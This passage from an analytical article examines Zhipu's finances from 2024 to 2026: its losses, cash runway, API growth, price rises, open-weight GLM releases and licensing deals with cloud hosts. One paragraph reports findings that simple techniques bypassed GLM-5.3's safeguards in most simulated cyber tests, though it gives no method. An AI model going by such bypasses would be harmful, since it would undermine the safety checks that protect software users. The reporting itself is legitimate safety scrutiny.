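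Large organisations can also be slow to pay. The amounts that customers and others owed Zhipu rose by RMB 415.0 million in 2024, more than its revenue for the year. Part of that increase may not have been unpaid customer bills, but Zhipu also recorded a loss of RMB 17.0 million on money it did not expect to recover.

### Cash and the path to profit

At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had RMB 8,943.1 million available in cash, short-term investments and bank facilities. At the rate it used cash in the first half of the year, RMB 327.3 million a month, this would last about 27 months, until early 2028. The net proceeds of the main share offer would add roughly eleven months.

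This estimate is generous because it includes bank facilities, and Zhipu would have to repay anything it borrowed from them. It also assumes that monthly spending would stay at its early 2025 level. Monthly spending had risen from RMB 3.0 million in 2022 to RMB 105.9 million in 2023 and RMB 194.5 million in 2024. If it doubled from the early 2025 level, the same RMB 8,943.1 million would last less than 14 months.

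Zhipu told investors, under the heading "Path to Profitability", that it would increase revenue by improving its models and finding customers in new industries. It also planned to make research more efficient and control its administrative and marketing costs. According to Caixin Global, it had already cut its workforce from nearly 1,000 to about 800 by mid-2025. Zhipu still expected a significantly larger net loss for 2025 than for 2024.

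Zhipu spent RMB 1,988 million on research, sales and administration in the first half of 2025, and half of its revenue was left after direct costs. To cover those expenses, it would have needed revenue of about RMB 3,980 million in six months, 21 times what it earned. That is nearly RMB 8 billion a year, when Frost & Sullivan put the entire Chinese market at RMB 5.3 billion in 2024. The consultancy expected the market to reach RMB 101.1 billion by 2030, so such revenue was conceivable within a few years. But Zhipu's costs would have to grow much more slowly than its sales, and from 2022 to 2024 they had grown faster.

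Osawa thought the filings of Zhipu and MiniMax showed how hard it is for smaller AI companies that have no older, profitable business to support them. Alibaba can pay for models from its other income, and DeepSeek's parent company is a hedge fund. Julian Sun, an analyst at Gartner, drew a more cautious conclusion in *当AI必须展示其盈亏* (2026), which contrasted an application-led strategy with an infrastructure-first one and advised companies that use AI to reconsider their choice of partners and the returns they expect.

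Investors were divided too. Wang Lixing, chief executive of the investment bank China Renaissance, thought that the market had begun to judge AI companies by their models and the applications they delivered, according to Caixin Global. When Zhipu first planned its listing, Xiao Bing of Fortune Venture Capital told DIGITIMES that the competition between model developers was "still anyone's game". Zhou cited an unnamed investor who said Zhipu was listing partly because it was using up its cash so quickly.

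### A forecast that favours closed models

Five months after releasing GLM-4.5 as an open model, Zhipu published a prospectus forecasting that open models would drive technical innovation and collaboration, while "closed-source models will take the lead in commercial applications and enterprise services". That forecast is in some tension with the decision to release GLM-4.5 openly. ChinaTalk presented it as Zhipu's own view. It comes from the industry chapter, where forecasts are Frost & Sullivan's unless otherwise noted, but Zhipu paid for that research and chose to publish it.

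According to the chapter, open models make experiments cheaper and are easier to adapt, while closed models offer steadier performance and better support. But a company can also sell support for an open model, and Zhipu's on-premise business was already set up to do so. Closed models have a clearer advantage in the cloud, because other hosts cannot offer the same model at a lower price. If the forecast is right, Zhipu opened its best model just when it most needed its cloud business to become profitable.

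ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* took the argument further, describing "rushed IPOs" by Chinese developers that could not afford to spend tens of billions of dollars like the leading American developers. It argued that they were turning to closed models to earn money and attract investors, and that smaller open models could help them find customers abroad but would not pay for the largest computing clusters. Zhipu's accounts to June 2025 support the concern about cost. They offer less support for closed models as the remedy, since Zhipu kept its best models closed throughout 2024 and its cloud margin still fell almost to zero.

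## 2026, growth in API sales and continuing losses

Zhipu's cloud business became profitable before research and overheads in the second half of 2025, just after the company started giving away its best model. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reported revenue of RMB 724.3 million, more than twice the 2024 figure, and a loss of RMB 4,718.2 million. Cloud revenue was RMB 190.4 million, at a gross margin of 18.9%. Of that revenue, RMB 29.1 million came in the first half and the remaining RMB 161.3 million, more than five times as much, came in the second.

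The table compares three half-years, in millions of RMB. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the annual totals minus the first-half figures. The 2026 figures come from Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| Cloud gross margin | −0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
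| On-premise revenue | 161.8 | 372.2 | 128.7 |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Total revenue | 190.9 | 533.5 | 953.9 |
| Research spending | 1,594.7 | 1,585.8 | 2,131.2 |
| Loss | 2,357.9 | 2,360.3 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752.0 | 1,430.0 | 1,964.1 |

Most of the improvement in the cloud margin had happened by the end of 2025. Zhipu attributed it to more efficient computing, larger scale and higher prices. Cloud revenue then grew fivefold again in early 2026, but the margin rose by only about two percentage points, because every additional token still requires computing power.

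### Revenue and losses in the first half of 2026

Zhipu now divides its revenue by product as well as by where the model runs. "Open platform and API" is a new name for cloud-based deployment, and it brought in 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The other three categories are general-purpose models (RMB 67.0 million), agents that carry out multi-step work for companies (RMB 55.6 million) and technical services (RMB 6.1 million). Together they equal the on-premise total, so the new figures can be compared with those in the prospectus.

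On-premise revenue fell by 20.5% from a year earlier. The whole decline came from general-purpose models, whose sales fell from RMB 147.6 million to RMB 67.0 million. Zhipu attributed the decline to choosing projects more selectively and to some customers moving to its cloud service. But on-premise general-purpose models are also the product that a free flagship model replaces most directly. The accounts don't show how much of the decline came from each cause.

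Gross profit was RMB 251.6 million. Research cost RMB 2,131.2 million, more than twice the company's revenue. Without that spending, Zhipu would have lost about RMB 15 million from operations, compared with about RMB 300 million a year earlier.

Zhipu's reported loss narrowed by 12.1%, while its adjusted loss grew by the same percentage. The difference is mainly due to the liability for investors' rights to sell their shares back to the company, which stood at RMB 10,072.8 million at the end of 2025 and became equity at the listing on 8 January. Zhipu therefore recorded an expense on it for only about a week of 2026, RMB 22.1 million compared with RMB 429.3 million a year earlier. This RMB 407.2 million reduction exceeds the RMB 285.9 million improvement in the reported loss.

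Even the adjusted loss makes the business look a little better than it was, because it includes RMB 194.5 million of gains from associated companies and other investments, up from RMB 23.9 million a year earlier. Without those gains, the adjusted loss would have grown by about 22%.

### The $1.6 billion annualised figure

After publishing the results, Zhipu's management told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion (about RMB 10.8 billion) in August, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). It had been $1 billion in early July. If Zhipu calculated the August figure by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, its revenue that month was about $133 million, nearly as much as the $142 million it booked in the first half.

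The increase is large, but the $1.6 billion figure is an annualized rate, not a year's actual sales. Zhipu will take in that much over a year only if subscribers renew and API customers keep using the models as heavily as they did in August.

That rate would not cover Zhipu's costs either. The company spent RMB 2,412 million on research, sales and administration in the first half and kept 26.4% of revenue after direct costs. At that margin and level of spending, it would need about RMB 18.3 billion of revenue a year to cover these expenses, 1.7 times the August rate.

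### New money from investors

Investors therefore continued to pay for most of the research. On 13 July 2026, Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly fourteen times the price in its January offer. The sale raised HK$31.4 billion, or about RMB 27.2 billion, which would pay for more than six years of research at the early 2026 rate of spending. The company also planned to list in Shanghai. Its bank loans had risen from RMB 689.5 million to RMB 2,224.8 million in the first half of the year.

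The share price was volatile. 财新网 reported in June that Zhipu's market value had passed one trillion, evidently in Hong Kong dollars. The shares traded at HK$702 on the morning of 6 October, according to 东方财富网's *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成* (2026). That was six times the January offer price but less than half of what investors had paid in July.

### Price rises and the computing shortage

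Zhipu cut its prices in 2024 to compete, but in February 2026 it raised the price of the GLM Coding Plan by 30% and ended discounts for new customers. The plan had attracted more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of the 2025 results. By March, API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025, and by the end of August the average increase was about 101%.

Zhipu could raise prices because it had more demand than computing power. The company said the shortage began in February and linked it to OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer. Such an agent may call the model many times to finish one job, so it uses far more tokens than a conversation does. In March, Zhipu launched a separate subscription for these agents, the Claw Plan, which gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days.

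To increase capacity, the company ran its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It said its computing cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. Its prepayments to suppliers, mainly for computing, rose from RMB 116.3 million to RMB 1,243.7 million in six months.

Zhipu's revenue per token probably did not rise, although the company summarised its year as "volumes surge while prices rise". It reported that token use grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August. August revenue, as implied by the annualised rate, was only about 33 times the cloud business's monthly average in late 2025. Heavy use by subscribers, who don't pay per token, could explain the gap. So could GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model released in August at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

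### Open releases from GLM-5 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu continued to publish the weights of its main models, but it usually gave paying customers access first.

| Model | Paid access in 2026 | Weights published | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February | February | MIT License |
| GLM-5.1 | late March, subscribers | 7 April | MIT License |
| GLM-5.2 | by 15 June, subscribers | 16 June | MIT License |
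| GLM-5.3 | launch 14 August, API 19 August | 28 August | GLM-5.3 licence |
| GLM-5.4 | subscribers 23 November, API 2 December | planned, no date given | not announced |

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency that writes about AI. It is about twice the size of GLM-4.5. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 744 gigabytes, which leaves almost no working space on a server with eight Nvidia H20 chips. So fewer companies can run it themselves, even though it is free.

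The next flagship could be much harder to run. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would need four such servers. As open models grow, small customers are less able to run them in place of the developer's API, and more of the competition comes from other cloud companies that host them.

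GLM-5.4 uses a "Loop Transformer", which passes its calculations through the same layers several times so that the model can reason for longer without more parameters. 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reported that Zhipu would open the API after a safety assessment and planned to publish the weights "responsibly". TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) added that many subscribers received a 50% larger allowance for the new model. When the API opened nine days later, Zhipu charged the same price as for the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

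### The GLM-5.3 licence and security concerns

GLM-5.2 still carried the MIT License, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI computing. Zhipu wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Users may still run, adapt and sell the model, but noze's *GLM-5.3* describes one new condition for companies that give others access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a Zhipu security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Zhipu decides what the review covers.

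Zhipu presented the condition as a safety measure. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company had also tested the model for two extra weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open models with such cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

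Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in this argument because they compete with Zhipu and keep their best models closed, but CAISI has no such interest. Zhipu replied to such concerns in its interim results, arguing that outsiders cannot examine a model's safety unless it is open. It also offered free security checks to maintainers of open-source software. This shows how defenders can benefit, but Zhipu still cannot withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

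### Other companies that sell GLM

The largest cloud providers are the companies best able to undercut Zhipu. Under the new licence, many of them now need Zhipu's approval to host the model because they exceed the $10 billion threshold.

On 6 October, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, and agreed to share revenue with Zhipu based on use. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* reported similar agreements with several other foreign cloud companies and with Alibaba Cloud, and an agreement in principle with Huawei Cloud. Zhipu has not said that it made payment a condition of passing the review, but the deals came within six weeks of the licence change and earn Zhipu money from customers it would otherwise have lost to other hosts.

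东方财富网 compared the arrangement with Anthropic's. Anthropic reportedly made $2.16 billion of its 2025 sales, or 47%, through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and paid them about 16% of that amount. Zhipu has not published the share it receives, which may be smaller than Anthropic's because Anthropic's models are closed and a cloud company cannot offer them without Anthropic's agreement.

Smaller hosts don't need a review. Featherless's *GLM 5.3* (2026) lists the model at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, more than twelve times Zhipu's lowest prices for GLM-4.5 a year earlier. GLM-5.3 is a larger and better model, but the comparison suggests that competition between hosts did not keep prices near their 2025 level while computing power was scarce. Rival hosts also take fewer sales from Zhipu during a shortage, because Zhipu could not have served every customer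 itself.

There is no public figure for the share of GLM use that other hosts handle. The closest evidence comes from Databricks, an American data company that offers access to many models. GLM accounted for more than 60% of the tokens that Databricks customers used on open-weight models, according to figures to 2 November in 第一财经's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026). Use through other hosts is therefore substantial, but Zhipu has not disclosed the agreements that determine how much it earns from it.

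Some hosts now have access before the weights are public. 第一财经's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026) reported that ByteDance's cloud began selling GLM-5.4 on 2 December, the same day as Zhipu's own API. ByteDance could not have downloaded the model freely, so it must have had an agreement with Zhipu. A closed model could reach customers in the same way.

### Whether open release caused the growth

The timing gives some support to the idea that openness helped, since Zhipu's cloud revenue rose more than fivefold in the half-year when it published GLM-4.5. But Zhipu also launched the Coding Plan and improved its models in those months, and its accounts don't show how much each change contributed to the growth.

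Growth in 2026 is harder to attribute to openness, because Zhipu was already giving away its flagship models when the year began. The models did improve a great deal, however. GLM scores on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 for GLM-4.6 to 60 for GLM-5.3 in about eleven months, while the cost of completing a task stayed at around $0.20. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Zhipu credits quality for its growth, and said that every sharp increase in revenue had followed an improvement in its models.

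Between the start of the year and the end of August, registered users increased 2.4-fold, daily paying users about sevenfold, and token use more than 40-fold. Most of the growth in token use therefore came from heavier use by each customer, as one would expect from programming agents. This suggests that the free models did not work mainly by bringing in new people, though their openness may have helped to attract the additional paying users.

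In August, before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu offered it anonymously as "Ox-Alpha" on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a programming tool. Users could not download the model. Within a week it was the most used model on both services, with more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Developers often offer such test models for free, so this is weak evidence about what people will pay for, but it shows that a good model can attract very heavy use without open weights or a well-known name.

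Price also mattered. *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reported that Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans and that Chinese developers were trying to win users put off by rising American prices. Zhipu could double its API prices and still be cheaper. It had no need to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic in mainland China, where they don't offer their services. The interim accounts don't divide sales between China and other countries, so it is unclear how much this advantage mattered.

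Other Chinese developers also grew quickly, so demand was evidently rising across the industry. 财新网 reported that MiniMax's annualised revenue had passed $800 million in August and that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 in July. Like Zhipu, both companies publish model weights, so their growth doesn't show how a similar company with only closed models would have fared.

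东方财富网 warned that releasing models openly could divert API income even as it spreads their use. Zhipu replies that open source is not a cost, because wide distribution is "a prerequisite for the model to receive real-world task feedback". This is only partly convincing. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so Zhipu learns about the people who use it only when they report problems or publish their work. It learns much more from its own API customers, whom it could also have served with a closed model.
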